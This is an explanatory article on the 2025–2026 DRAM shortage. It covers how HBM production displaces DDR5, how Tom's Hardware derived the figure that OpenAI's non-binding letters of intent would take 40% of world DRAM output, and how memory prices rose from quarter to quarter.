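# How the press linked Sam Altman's remark on home-computer memory to DRAM prices and OpenAI's memory buying

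## Memory chips, and why data centres and home computers compete for them

On 29 October 2026 the podcast *Cheeky Pint* released an interview with Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Altman called it "quite terrible" for so much of the world's memory to sit in personal computers, as TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung* reported a week later. Memory prices had already been rising for a year, and according to a widely repeated report, OpenAI had secured 40% of the world's supply, so news outlets linked the remark to both within two days.

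DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which shoppers call RAM, is the fast working memory of computers, phones and servers. When someone opens a program or a photograph, the computer copies it from the drive into DRAM, where the processor can access it quickly. Burch (2026), in *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?*, puts the delay at tens of nanoseconds for DRAM and microseconds for the flash chips in a solid-state drive. Unlike the drive, DRAM loses its contents when the power goes off. A PC with too little DRAM has to keep swapping data with the drive, which slows it down, so people who edit video or run AI models at home tend to buy more.

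An AI server uses DRAM for the same purpose on a much larger scale. A language model consists of billions of numbers, and the processor has to read a large part of them for each word or piece of a word it produces, while keeping the state of every user's conversation in memory. The processor spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. According to TrendForce's *Micron Warns AI Memory Wall Worsens* (2026), Raghu Sriramaneni, an engineer at the memory maker Micron, told the Hot Chips conference in August 2026 that the computing performance of AI processors roughly triples every two years, while the speed at which their memory can supply data less than doubles.

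To narrow that gap, manufacturers build high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. They stack DRAM chips, link them through tiny vertical channels in the silicon, and mount the stacks beside the processor in the same package. Sriramaneni described a recent package with two GPUs, the processors that do most AI calculation, and eight stacks of twelve memory chips each. Memory makes up about 90% of that package's silicon area.

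AI servers also need a lot of ordinary DRAM for the general-purpose processors (CPUs) that hand work to the GPUs. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, put the amount at 1.5 terabytes per CPU in the newest server racks from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. That is nearly three times as much as in the previous generation, the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 reported in *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). It is enough memory for more than ninety laptops with 16 gigabytes each. Data centres are also using more CPUs, moving from about one for every four GPUs towards one for one, because AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, give the CPUs more to do.

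### One kind of wafer

Factories make every type of DRAM by printing many copies of a chip on the same kind of silicon disc, called a wafer, and then sawing them apart. DDR5, the current standard for desktop PCs and many servers, comes on modules that owners can replace. Phones and thin laptops use LPDDR5X, which draws less power and is soldered to the circuit board. The chip designs differ, so nobody can turn a finished DDR5 chip into HBM, but the same factories can make either, and the maker chooses which to produce from each wafer. The industry therefore measures capacity in wafer starts, the number of wafers that enter production each month. Burch cites estimates of about 680,000 a month for Samsung and 620,000 for SK hynix, the two big South Korean makers, in February 2026.

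In Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra described a "3-to-1 trade ratio with DDR5", meaning that one gigabyte of HBM takes the wafer capacity that could have produced three gigabytes of DDR5. He said that the ratio rises with each generation. According to ServeTheHome's *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Micron attributes the ratio to chip design, packaging and manufacturing complexity. The vertical channels and many extra connections take up room on each chip, and one bad layer can spoil a whole stack.

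Suppose a maker starts 100 wafers a month, and each wafer yields either three units of DDR5, the memory in ordinary modules, or one unit of HBM. If 18 wafers go to HBM, the maker produces 246 units of DDR5 and 18 of HBM. If it then switches 12 more wafers to HBM, HBM output rises by 12 units, to 30, and DDR5 output falls by 36 units, to 210, a cut of about 15%. To make 246 units of DDR5 again while still giving 30% of its wafers to HBM, the maker would have to start about 117 wafers a month.

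The shares in the example are estimates from TrendForce, a Taiwanese firm whose surveys of memory prices the industry follows closely. *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimates how much of the world's DRAM wafer input the three largest makers devote to HBM, and how much of the world's memory that input produces. The last column below is calculated from the other two by division.

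| End of year | HBM's share of DRAM wafers | HBM's share of DRAM output, in bits | Wafers per bit, HBM against all other DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 8% | 2.5 to 1 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 22% | 9% | 2.9 to 1 |
| 2027 (forecast) | 30% | 13% | 2.9 to 1 |

These ratios are close to Micron's. That is a useful check on Micron's figure, because the company sells both products and benefits when customers believe scarcity is unavoidable. Other estimates are higher, including an earlier one of four to one from TrendForce (2025). Three to one is a fair working value, though it will change as the designs change.

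The example leaves out growth in total supply, though. Newer production processes fit more memory onto each wafer, and Micron expected the industry to ship around 20% more DRAM bits in 2026 than in 2025. Combined with TrendForce's shares, that forecast implies that the supply of DRAM other than HBM would still grow by nearly a fifth. So the shift to HBM slows the growth in ordinary memory supply, but it probably doesn't explain the whole shortage of memory for home computers.

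Much of the rest comes from servers that use the same DDR5 as a PC. In the second quarter of 2026 the makers gave most of their additional capacity to server memory, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). They had a financial incentive to do so, because by TrendForce's calculation a wafer of 64-gigabyte DDR5 server modules brought in more revenue and profit than a wafer of HBM from the first quarter of 2026. A person shopping for a PC upgrade therefore competes with data centres both for the wafers that could become HBM and for DDR5 itself.

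### Three makers and two kinds of price

Three companies make most of the world's DRAM. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung took 37.8% of the industry's revenue, SK hynix 28.7% and the American company Micron 20.6%, according to the TrendForce ranking in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Together they took 87%. Counterpoint's figures for the same quarter are nearly identical, with a further 9% for CXMT, a Chinese maker. Fortune (2026) gave the three a combined 95% of production, which is hard to reconcile with CXMT's share and looks more like the position of a few years ago. The HBM market is even more concentrated. TechRadar cites a Counterpoint estimate that Samsung and SK hynix alone take 83% of the revenue.

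Large customers such as PC brands, phone makers and cloud companies negotiate a contract price with these makers, usually for a quarter at a time. The spot price is what a buyer pays for immediate delivery on the open market, and it can change daily. When buyers panic, spot prices react first and can overshoot, while contract prices follow at the next round of talks. A percentage change in one is therefore a poor guide to the other, and two accurate headlines about the same month can give very different numbers. HBM makers agree prices for a year ahead, which is how DDR5 could overtake HBM in revenue per wafer during a sharp rise in DDR5 prices.

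Since the shortage began, the biggest buyers have moved towards multi-year agreements. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* notes that these make them less dependent on the spot market. TrendForce estimates that by late 2026 nearly half of the volume customers were buying was covered by long-term agreements with a price ceiling. Small firms that assemble memory modules for shops, and the shops' customers, have no such ceiling.

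### Why the makers cannot simply produce more

High prices eventually bring more supply, but a memory factory takes years to build. The bottleneck is cleanroom space, the dust-free halls that house the machines. A maker has to get permits, construct and fit out the building, install the equipment, and then raise the yield of good chips to a profitable level. Silicon Almanac's *The memory cycle* collects the dates companies have announced for their projects. Samsung needed about two years from breaking ground at Pyeongtaek in May 2015 to mass production, which is quick. Micron broke ground on a factory in Idaho in September 2022 and aimed to start production in 2025, but it now expects the first wafers in mid-2027. Buying an existing building shortens the wait but doesn't eliminate it. Micron completed its purchase of cleanroom space in Taiwan in March 2026 and does not expect meaningful shipments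 from it until mid-2027.

Micron plans to have a second Idaho factory running by the end of 2028 and expects supply from New York in 2030 and beyond. SK hynix announced in June 2026 that it would bring forward the timetable for its Yongin factory cluster by twelve years, but warned that even this would not meet the AI demand it expects, as Wang (2026) reported in *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*. Counterpoint does not expect the main new factories to begin production before 2028.

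Besides the long construction time, makers are also wary of expanding because expansion has ruined them or their rivals before. When prices are high, they are all tempted to build at once, the new factories open together some years later, and the price collapses. Once a factory is built, most of its cost is already spent, so its owner keeps producing even at very low prices. Economists described the same pattern among American pig farmers in the 1920s.

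DRAM makers have gone through repeated slumps. The market researcher iSuppli estimated that from late 2007 they were selling below even their cash costs, and that the industry's operating losses for 2008 were $7 billion. Qimonda of Germany filed for insolvency in January 2009. Japan's Elpida also filed in February 2012, citing the industry's investments of 2006 and 2007 among the causes, and Micron bought it the next year. Of about twenty major DRAM suppliers in the mid-1990s, six remained by 2022, according to IC Insights research cited by Silicon Almanac.

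The most recent bust, in 2023, still affects the present shortage. Micron's revenue halved, from $30.76 billion to $15.54 billion in the fiscal year that ended that August, and the company lost $5.83 billion, according to Micron's *Increasing demand and disciplined supply improving industry outlook* (2023). SK hynix went from an operating profit of 6.8 trillion won in 2022 to a loss of 7.7 trillion, according to the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES. Micron responded by cutting its wafer starts by close to 30%, and SK hynix planned to spend less than half of the 19 trillion won it had invested the year before, as Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Turns to Loss for the First Time in 10 Years* reported.

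When a company postpones a factory in a slump, it lacks that factory's output in the next boom. SK hynix had planned to start building its M15X factory in October 2022 to be ready for an upturn it expected in 2025. In April 2024 it announced that construction would start at the end of that month and that it planned to finish in November 2025. The upturn came roughly when the company had predicted, but the factory was not ready in time.

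Despite this, the makers are expanding. Micron raised its planned investment for fiscal 2026 from about $20 billion to about $27 billion within six months. But by July 2026 a rally in memory shares had stalled because investors feared that spending on AI data centres could end in another surplus, as Wang (2026) described in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*. Makers therefore want to know how firm their customers' orders are before they start building factories.

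### Letters of intent and supply contracts

How firm the commitment is depends on the kind of document the customer has signed. A supply contract commits the parties to quantities, delivery dates, and a price or a way of setting one, and a party that backs out can owe damages. By December 2025, Micron had agreements of this sort on price and volume for its entire 2026 output of HBM.

A letter of intent comes before a binding purchase contract. It states what the parties plan to do, normally without an enforceable duty to buy or sell, though they may bind themselves on side matters such as confidentiality. Either party can usually withdraw if the talks fail or its plans shrink. A customer that has signed only a letter of intent has not yet bought any memory, and a maker that builds a factory because of one bears the risk that the orders never come. OpenAI's October 2025 agreements with Samsung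 and SK hynix, the source of the 40% figure, were letters of intent.

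## October 2025: OpenAI's letters of intent and the origin of the 40% figure

On 1 October 2025 Altman met South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, at the presidential office in Seoul. Jay Y. Lee, executive chairman of Samsung Electronics, and Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Group, the conglomerate that includes SK hynix, also attended. OpenAI (2025) then announced that Samsung and SK were joining Stargate, the data-centre programme it runs with Oracle, SoftBank and other partners.

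Altman signed the agreements at separate meetings with the two groups, according to The Korea Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix to supply chips for OpenAI’s $500 billion Stargate project*. Under the letter of intent with Samsung, Samsung Electronics would supply memory, and Samsung SDS, which provides IT services, would help design and run data centres. Samsung C&T and Samsung Heavy Industries would work with OpenAI on floating data centres. OpenAI signed a letter of intent with SK for memory from SK hynix, and a memorandum of understanding, also preliminary, for a data centre that SK Telecom would help build in south-west Korea.

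Investors took the memory deals seriously. The Edge Singapore reported that shares in SK hynix rose 12%, to their highest in more than two decades, although it called the deals "initial agreements".

### The same number in three announcements

OpenAI, Samsung and SK each published an announcement that day with the figure of 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, but they described it differently.

| | OpenAI | Samsung | SK Group |
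|---|---|---|---|
| What the 900,000 is | A production target for the two makers | OpenAI's projected demand for memory | OpenAI's demand for HBM |
| How the company qualifies it | "targeting" | "projected to reach up to" | "up to" |
| Type of memory | "advanced memory chips" | DRAM, type not specified | HBM |
| What the maker would do | "scale up production" | "contribute toward meeting this need" | Set up production able to meet the demand |
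| Price, delivery dates, volume per year | Not given | Not given | Not given; volumes left to further talks |

OpenAI wrote that Samsung and SK hynix planned to expand production, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month at an accelerated capacity rollout". That can't be the two companies' total output, because they were already making more. Digitimes' *OpenAI's massive memory deal with Samsung and SK Hynix signals shift* gives industry estimates of 600,000 to 650,000 wafers a month for Samsung and about 500,000 for SK hynix, or at least 1.1 million together. OpenAI presumably meant production for its own use or production of some advanced types of memory, but it didn't say which.

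Samsung (2025) presented the number as OpenAI's needs rather than its own factories' output. It promised only to contribute, and almost any quantity would fulfil that promise.

SK Group (2025) made the most ambitious statement, saying that SK hynix would set up a production system able to meet OpenAI's HBM demand "for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers per month". SK described this as more than double the capacity of the whole HBM industry. SK hynix could not have met that demand alone, since its total DRAM capacity was only about 500,000 wafers a month. The 900,000 is best understood as one total for both makers, and none of the announcements divides it between them.

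SK's comparison with the HBM industry fits other estimates. TrendForce put HBM's share of DRAM wafers at 18% at the end of 2025. The 40% figure rests on an estimate that the world's factories could start 2.25 million DRAM wafers a month. By that estimate, about 405,000 wafers a month went to HBM, and the 900,000 for OpenAI is 2.2 times as many. So if the demand was for HBM, as SK wrote, the makers could not have come close to meeting it when Altman signed.

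Press reports added some details, though the price remained unknown. The South Korean business daily Maeil Business gave a date, "by 2029", in *Samsung, SK hynix to supply chips to OpenAI*. According to Digitimes, an industry source quoted by ZDNet Korea thought the number reflected OpenAI's outlook for the next five to ten years. TrendForce's *OpenAI’s Stargate 900k DRAM Wafers Could Hit 40% of Global Output* cites Maeil Business as expecting the memory to be mostly HBM, with Samsung also supplying graphics memory and a low-power type that can do some computing itself.

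### How Tom's Hardware calculated 40%

The 40% figure comes from Anton Shilov's Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI's Stargate project to consume up to 40% of global DRAM output*, which compared the 900,000 wafers with an estimate of the world's DRAM capacity. None of the three companies mentioned that figure.

Shilov started from 2024, when DRAM factories had a capacity of 2.07 million wafer starts a month. That was 22% of the capacity of all chip factories that use the standard 300-millimetre wafer. Analysts expected DRAM capacity to grow by 8.7% in 2025:

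2.07 million × 1.087 = 2.25 million wafers a month

900,000 ÷ 2.25 million = 0.40, or 40%

The arithmetic is correct, but the two numbers refer to different times. The 900,000 is a level OpenAI's demand might reach at an unspecified date, while the 2.25 million is capacity in 2025. If demand takes until 2029 to reach that level, the makers will have added capacity by then, and the share will be smaller than 40%.

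Shilov also switched between capacity, the number of wafers that factories could start, and output, what they produce. His headline refers to output. The difference was probably small in late 2025, when the makers had strong reasons to run their factories near capacity. He also hedged the claim inconsistently. He wrote "up to 40%" in the headline and "may represent around 40%" in one sentence, but in another he wrote that Stargate "plans to consume 40% of it".

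Other trade publications soon repeated the result. Digitimes described the 2.25 million as expected production. TrendForce's news desk, which is separate from its research team, also published the 40% and credited it to Tom's Hardware. A reader who saw the figure in all three places might have thought three groups of analysts agreed on it, when there was only one calculation.

### How the share changes with the denominator

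Other estimates of world production are much lower. Maeil Business put it at about 1.5 million wafers a month, which makes OpenAI's figure 60% of the total. *OpenAI Wants 900,000 Memory Wafers a Month*, a 2026 article on the technology site Live in the Future, estimated 1.57 million, which makes OpenAI's share 57%, though the headline gives 56%. The article took Samsung and SK hynix's combined output to be 1.1 million wafers a month and divided it by their 70% share of the DRAM market. If the 70% is a share of revenue, as such figures usually are, it may not match their share of wafers.

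Both totals look too low. Burch cites estimates for February 2026 that put Samsung and SK hynix at a combined 1.3 million wafers a month. A world total of 1.5 million would leave 200,000 for Micron, CXMT and everyone else, yet Micron alone earned more than half as much from DRAM as Samsung in the third quarter of 2026. If Micron earns about as much per wafer as Samsung, it must produce well over 300,000 a month. The world total is therefore probably closer to 2 million, which would put OpenAI's figure between 40% and 50% of capacity at the time.

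The result for 2029, the year in the Maeil Business report, depends on how fast the industry expands. The table shows the result if capacity grows by 5% a year or by 8.7%, the rate Shilov used for 2025. Both rates are illustrative assumptions, and the higher one is optimistic given the slow start of the new factories.

| What the 900,000 wafers are compared with | Wafers a month | OpenAI's share |
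|---|---|---|
| World capacity in 2025, Tom's Hardware | 2.25 million | 40% |
| The same, growing 5% a year to 2029 | 2.73 million | 33% |
| The same, growing 8.7% a year to 2029 | 3.14 million | 29% |
| World production in 2025, 매일경제 | 1.5 million | 60% |
| The same, growing 8.7% a year to 2029 | 2.09 million | 43% |
| World production in 2026, Live in the Future | 1.57 million | 57% |
| Samsung and SK hynix in 2025, Digitimes | 1.1 to 1.15 million | 78% to 82% |
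| Samsung and SK hynix in 2031, if they double their output | 2.2 million | 41% |

The last row uses the South Korean government's June 2026 target of doubling the country's DRAM output within five years. Live in the Future points out that even if the target were met, OpenAI's demand would take 41% of what the two companies made. That is close to the Tom's Hardware percentage, but it is for a different year and covers only two of the makers.

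The 900,000 wafers a month can be anything from 29% to 82%, depending on the denominator. Any of these shares would be extraordinary for a single customer, but the 40% figure holds only when a demand of 900,000 wafers a month is compared with the world's capacity in 2025.

### What the 40% does not measure

The 40% figure is based on how much memory OpenAI said in October 2025 that it might eventually want, not on recorded purchases. The announcements did not include how much it was already receiving.

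OpenAI signed only letters of intent, which are not orders. "Locked up" is a poor description in The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM With No Obligation to Buy*, even though the headline also mentions the missing obligation. Live in the Future's article is similarly inconsistent, describing the wafers as "contracted" but conceding in a list of limitations that the letters were not binding. It also cites a South Korean presidential adviser who described OpenAI as "seeking to order" that quantity by 2029.

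A share of wafers can also differ a lot from a share of memory in gigabytes. Suppose the world starts 100 wafers, each again yielding one unit of HBM or three of DDR5, and OpenAI's suppliers use 40 of them. If those 40 all become HBM and the other 60 all become DDR5, OpenAI gets 40 units out of 220, or 18% of the world's memory. If OpenAI takes DDR5 instead, while other customers have 18 wafers made into HBM and 42 into DDR5, it gets 120 units out of 264, or 45%. The announcements don't specify the type of memory clearly enough to show which case applies.

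The 40% is a share of wafers that supply phones, servers, cars and games consoles as well as home computers, so it isn't a share of the memory in home computers. A large order for HBM could still leave less memory for PCs, as industry sources quoted by Maeil Business warned.

It is also unclear how much of the 900,000 wafers would be additional demand. Memory makers normally sell HBM to companies such as Nvidia and AMD, which sell it on to data-centre operators as part of their GPUs. If OpenAI ordered HBM directly for chips of its own design and bought fewer Nvidia GPUs, part of its order would replace Nvidia's. SK wrote that SK hynix would support OpenAI's "GPU procurement strategy", which suggests that at least some of the memory was meant for GPUs from other companies. Adding OpenAI's wafers to a forecast of Nvidia's needs could therefore count some of the same memory twice.

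### The report that OpenAI would take undiced wafers

Tom's Hardware also relayed a Bloomberg report that Samsung and SK hynix would supply Stargate with undiced wafers, which are finished wafers not yet cut into individual chips.

The memory maker usually does the remaining work. It tests the chips on each wafer, cuts the wafer up and encloses the good chips in protective packages. For a DDR5 module, someone then mounts the packages on a circuit board. For HBM, the maker stacks and connects the bare chips, which requires specialised equipment. A buyer of undiced wafers has to do all this or pay another company to do it. OpenAI has no memory factory, and Shilov noted that it was unclear who would cut up the wafers and build the chips, stacks and modules.

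This arrangement could suit a company developing its own AI processors, since it could reserve the wafers first and decide later how to package them. It would also matter to the later accusation of hoarding, because a buyer with nobody to finish the wafers could do little except store them.

But the companies' own announcements don't support the report. SK referred to HBM products, and Samsung to DRAM. Samsung also said it could package memory with processors for OpenAI, which it would have less reason to mention if OpenAI wanted only raw wafers. The use of wafers as the unit isn't evidence either way, because the industry usually counts in wafers even for chips that leave the factory fully packaged.

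The only specific product that later reports connect with OpenAI is finished memory. In June 2026 OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño, a processor it had developed with the chip designer Broadcom to run AI models. 张's *OpenAI自研AI芯片再进一步！与三星合作扩大，或从HBM延伸至晶圆代工* cites Korean reports that Samsung supplies HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, for this chip, while the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the processor. Undiced wafers may have been an option in the 2025 talks, but there is no public sign that Samsung or SK hynix delivered any to OpenAI.

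### Whether a binding contract followed

By early December 2026 neither OpenAI nor any memory maker had announced a binding contract to replace the letters of intent.

The most obvious occasion for one was the San Francisco AI Summit on 24 July 2026, where President Lee's government announced chip partnerships worth $950 billion between Korean and American companies. Altman attended and met Lee separately. But *샌프란시스코서 글로벌 AI 투자 이니셔티브…9500억 달러 반도체 협력* (서, 2026) lists the six agreements from the event, and OpenAI is not a party to any of them.

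Three of the six agreements concerned memory. Samsung signed a $200 billion memorandum of understanding with Broadcom, covering HBM and processor manufacturing until 2030. SK Group signed a letter of intent with Nvidia worth more than $500 billion, for memory and data centres. Nam and Lee (2026) reported in *Samsung, SK, Hyundai expand AI partnerships with Big Tech firms* that SK hynix and Microsoft agreed to pursue a long-term supply of server memory. The other three were about data centres and the use of AI in business.

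Even these deals were less firm than officials made them sound. Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, described them as advance orders in which the buyers promised, "If you produce the memory chips, we will purchase them", according to The Korea Herald's *San Francisco visit turns Lee’s three flagship megaprojects into global investment*. The Broadcom and Nvidia documents were a memorandum and a letter of intent, the same sort of document OpenAI had signed nine months earlier.

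SK Group's share of the total was $750 billion, of which Nvidia accounted for a little over $500 billion. That leaves up to $250 billion for Microsoft and any other customers, whom The Korea Herald describes only as "other global technology companies". OpenAI could be one of them, although nobody involved has said that it is.

Chey said at the summit that OpenAI would need enormous computing power and had urged SK to supply it with chips directly, according to DealStreetAsia's *Samsung Elec, SK Group seal $950b deals*. His remark suggests that OpenAI was still asking for supply. The request would have been odd if SK hynix had already committed to delivering OpenAI's share of the 900,000 wafers, though OpenAI might have wanted more than an existing contract provided. Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, went further than Altman and said that his company had signed supply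 deals with both Samsung and SK hynix, but he gave no details.

The reported HBM4 for Jalapeño is better evidence that OpenAI gets memory under a real contract, since makers don't ship such parts on a letter of intent alone. But the buyer could be Broadcom, which helped develop the chip and has its own agreement with Samsung. 张 reported that the head of OpenAI's Korean business spoke on 9 September 2026 of notable progress with Samsung on next-generation chips, and that Samsung declined to confirm anything about its customers. The size of any purchase is unknown.

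Altman returned to Korea at the end of October 2026, two days after the podcast with his remark about home computers came out. On 31 October he met about 50 Samsung executives and had lunch with Chey and managers from SK hynix. TechRadar reported that he brought OpenAI's vice president of hardware, but that Samsung and SK announced no new supply agreement. More than a year after the signing, Jie (2026) wrote in *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* that the 900,000 wafers were a production target and "not a binding order".

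An unannounced contract could exist, because memory makers seldom name their customers. Samsung said in late October 2026 that it had sold all the HBM it would make in 2027. SK hynix said its production was effectively accounted for through 2029, though Jie noted that this included volumes still under negotiation as well as firm contracts. OpenAI may be among the customers for either company's output.

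## October 2025 to October 2026: how far memory prices rose and why

Between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, the contract price of ordinary DRAM rose about fivefold. Prices were already climbing in September 2025, before Altman signed the letters of intent on 1 October. Much of the rise came in the months after he signed, and some outlets blamed OpenAI for it. Prices kept climbing in spring 2026, even after OpenAI had reportedly dropped part of its building plans.

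### Contract prices quarter by quarter

TrendForce's main price measure covers conventional DRAM, meaning every type except HBM, and compares each quarter's contract prices with those of the quarter before.

| Quarter | Contract price, conventional DRAM | Contract price, HBM included | Industry revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | Rising; older DDR4 nearly doubled | No figure | $41.4 billion (+30.9%) |
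| Q4 2025 | +45–50% | +50–55% | $53.6 billion (+29.4%) |
| Q1 2026 | +93–98% | +80–85% (forecast) | $97.0 billion (+81%) |
| Q2 2026 | +58–63% (forecast) | No figure | $154.7 billion (+59.5%) |
| Q3 2026 | +13–18% (forecast) | No figure | $192.6 billion (+24.5%) |
| Q4 2026 | +10–15% (forecast) | +15–20% (forecast) | Quarter not over |

The outcomes for the first two quarters after the letters come from I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* and Evertiq's *DRAM prices surge* (2026), which both relay TrendForce. Each percentage builds on the one before, so the way to combine them is to multiply. From the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026 that gives:

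Low end: 1.45 × 1.93 × 1.58 × 1.13 = 5.0

High end: 1.50 × 1.98 × 1.63 × 1.18 = 5.7

Memory that cost $100 under a contract in summer 2025 would have cost $500 to $570 a year later, if the two forecasts were right. The revenue figures suggest that they were roughly right. Industry revenue grew 4.7-fold over the same year, which matches the 369% rise that Counterpoint reported. The 369% in the headline of TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* is this growth in revenue, though it looks like a price increase. Counterpoint reported that shipments rose by only about 4%. If that covers the same twelve months, the average price of a gigabit rose about 4.5-fold, to the $1.90 that 凤凰网 reported. At that price, the chips for 16 gigabytes of memory cost $243, though the average mixes cheap phone memory with expensive HBM.

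The average selling price rose less than the contract price of conventional DRAM, partly because makers sell some of their output at prices agreed earlier. In the fourth quarter of 2025, Samsung's average selling price rose about 40%, the most of the three big makers, according to Evertiq (2026), while prices in newly negotiated contracts rose 45–50%.

Other series show larger increases. 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) relays figures that TrendForce took from several press reports, with contract prices up about 80% in the second quarter of 2026, 40% in the third and 20% in the fourth. Those would make the year's increase more than sevenfold. They are hard to reconcile with third-quarter revenue, which grew 24.5%. If prices across the industry had risen 40% that quarter, shipments must have fallen, but according to Counterpoint they grew. The higher figures may describe particular products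 or customers.

### Server, PC, phone and HBM prices

Server memory led the rise. TrendForce last projected that server DRAM prices would rise 43–48% in the fourth quarter of 2025, far more than PC memory prices, according to a report listed by the reseller GII Research. PC memory then caught up. In February, TrendForce (2026) projected that PC memory contract prices would more than double in a single quarter, a record. Phone memory followed in the second quarter. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026) estimated that the price of LPDDR4X, an older type found in cheaper phones, would rise by at least 70–75%.

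In March 2026, DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's memory price service, said memory makers were deliberately using "catch-up pricing" to narrow the price gaps between different kinds of customers. If memory makers can earn more by using a wafer for server memory, a PC maker has to offer them a similar return to get it.

HBM prices moved differently. In the second quarter of 2025 the generation then in use, HBM3e, cost more than four times as much as DDR5. That October, TrendForce expected HBM contract prices to fall in 2026 because the three makers were competing harder and buyers had healthy stocks. Evertiq reported that SK hynix's average price grew less than its rivals' in the second quarter of 2026 because HBM made up more of its shipments. This had reversed by late 2026, when TrendForce's forecast for the fourth quarter was higher with HBM included than without it. Jie cites TrendForce's estimate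 that the average HBM price will rise 121% in 2027. Part of that increase comes from customers moving to the more expensive HBM4, so the price of a given product will rise less.

### Spot and shop prices

Spot prices started rising later than contract prices and rose further. On 10 September 2025, contract prices for server and phone DRAM were already going up, but spot trading in DDR5 was quiet, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025). By late February 2026, Burch writes, DDR5 spot prices had risen 600% in six months, to seven times their earlier level. Contract prices had not quite tripled by the end of that quarter.

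In March, The Telegraph reported that TrendForce had tracked a 700% rise in memory chip prices over a year, and PC Gamer repeated the figure. It was almost certainly a rise in spot prices. Nobody paying contract prices had seen an increase close to that size. Those who bought memory in small amounts, including the assemblers that supply shops, paid something close to spot prices.

### Before the letters

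Memory prices were already rising in September 2025, before the letters, which rules out the simplest version of the claim about OpenAI, that the letters started the rise. Burch dates the first increases to early that month, when the storage company Sandisk raised prices by 10%. Micron followed with a 30% increase within two weeks. The price of DDR4 had nearly doubled over the summer, as the big makers wound down production.

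On 24 September, a week before Altman was in Seoul, TrendForce forecast that contract prices for conventional DRAM would rise another 8–13% in the fourth quarter. DRAMeXchange's *DRAM Prices to Continue Rising in 4Q25, Server Demand Surges Ahead* (2025) gives the reasons. The three big makers were moving their most advanced capacity to server memory and HBM, which left less for PCs and phones. American cloud companies planned to buy much more memory in 2026, and some were considering buying early and had become less sensitive to price. Phone brands were also ordering ahead to avoid running out.

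Memory inventories also fell, from nine and a half weeks of supply in July 2025 to three weeks in early December. They fell because memory went to customers who had ordered it, and a letter of intent does not by itself reduce stock. Burch reports that many companies had cut their safety stocks that summer because they were unsure about American tariffs, so they entered the autumn with little in reserve.

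### After the letters

The forecast of 24 September turned out far too low. TrendForce revised it twice in two months.

| Date of forecast | Expected rise in Q4 2025, conventional DRAM | Reasons TrendForce gave |
|---|---|---|
| 24 September | 8–13% | Capacity moving to server memory and HBM; early buying by US cloud companies |
| 29 October | 18–23% | Cloud companies expanding data centres and ordering more |
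| 26 November | 45–50% | Makers' stocks almost gone; cloud companies willing to pay, other buyers following |

The letters fall between the first and second rows, and this timing is the best evidence for the claim that they drove prices up. The Deep Dive argues that a signal of demand on that scale, binding or not, changed what the makers produced and charged. Burch also writes that the news pushed prices up further, although she names wider demand from cloud companies and AI labs as the main driver.

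The letters could plausibly have raised prices, but only through expectations, because they did not lead OpenAI to take any extra memory in October. Samsung and SK hynix had heard that one customer might want 900,000 wafers a month, so they had reason to hold out for higher prices from everyone else. Other customers had read the same news and had reason to sign quickly. According to the report listed by GII Research, Samsung's "aggressive quotes" influenced that quarter's server contracts, and talks with cloud companies had begun to cover 2027. No public document shows whether Samsung was thinking of OpenAI when it made those quotes.

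TrendForce didn't mention OpenAI in either revision. Its *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025), published four weeks after the letters, and its *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25, Micron’s Market Share Climbs* (2025) both credit cloud service providers around the world, a group that includes Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. In January 2026 TrendForce again wrote of American cloud companies that "lock in capacity" and force other buyers to accept higher prices, according to DRAMeXchange's *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications, Driving Across-the-Board Price Increases in 1Q26* (2026).

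TrendForce's notes don't mention OpenAI, but the demand they describe may still include memory bought for it. OpenAI rents much of its computing power, so other companies can order the memory for its models as part of their own servers. Oracle, for example, operates Stargate's flagship data centre in Abilene, Texas. TrendForce treats the cloud companies as a group and doesn't separate what they buy for OpenAI from what they buy for themselves.

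Still, the group as a whole is far bigger than OpenAI. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) projected that the major cloud companies' capital spending would grow 98% in 2026 and that DRAM and flash memory would take 47% of it. For 2027 it projected that spending would grow another 50% and memory's share would rise to 68%. Under those projections, the companies would spend more than twice as much on memory in 2027 as in 2026, and slightly less on everything else, including buildings and processors. That seems unlikely, and TrendForce has since lowered its forecast of memory revenue for 2027. But even half of the projected increase would keep memory scarce without OpenAI.

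Nvidia influences memory demand differently, by designing the machines that cloud companies buy. Its newest racks hold much more ordinary DRAM than earlier ones, so a customer that buys the same number of racks needs far more memory.

The size of the price rise is a poor measure of anyone's responsibility for it, because a moderate change in demand, or in expected demand, can have a huge effect on price. Buyers who can't do without memory will pay almost anything for it. For illustration, if a 10% price increase makes them cut their orders by only about 1%, a supply 15% short of what they would buy at the old price is enough to push the price up fivefold. On the evidence from autumn 2025, the letters probably sped up a rise that had other origins, but nobody has shown by how much.

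### The Abilene cutback of March 2026

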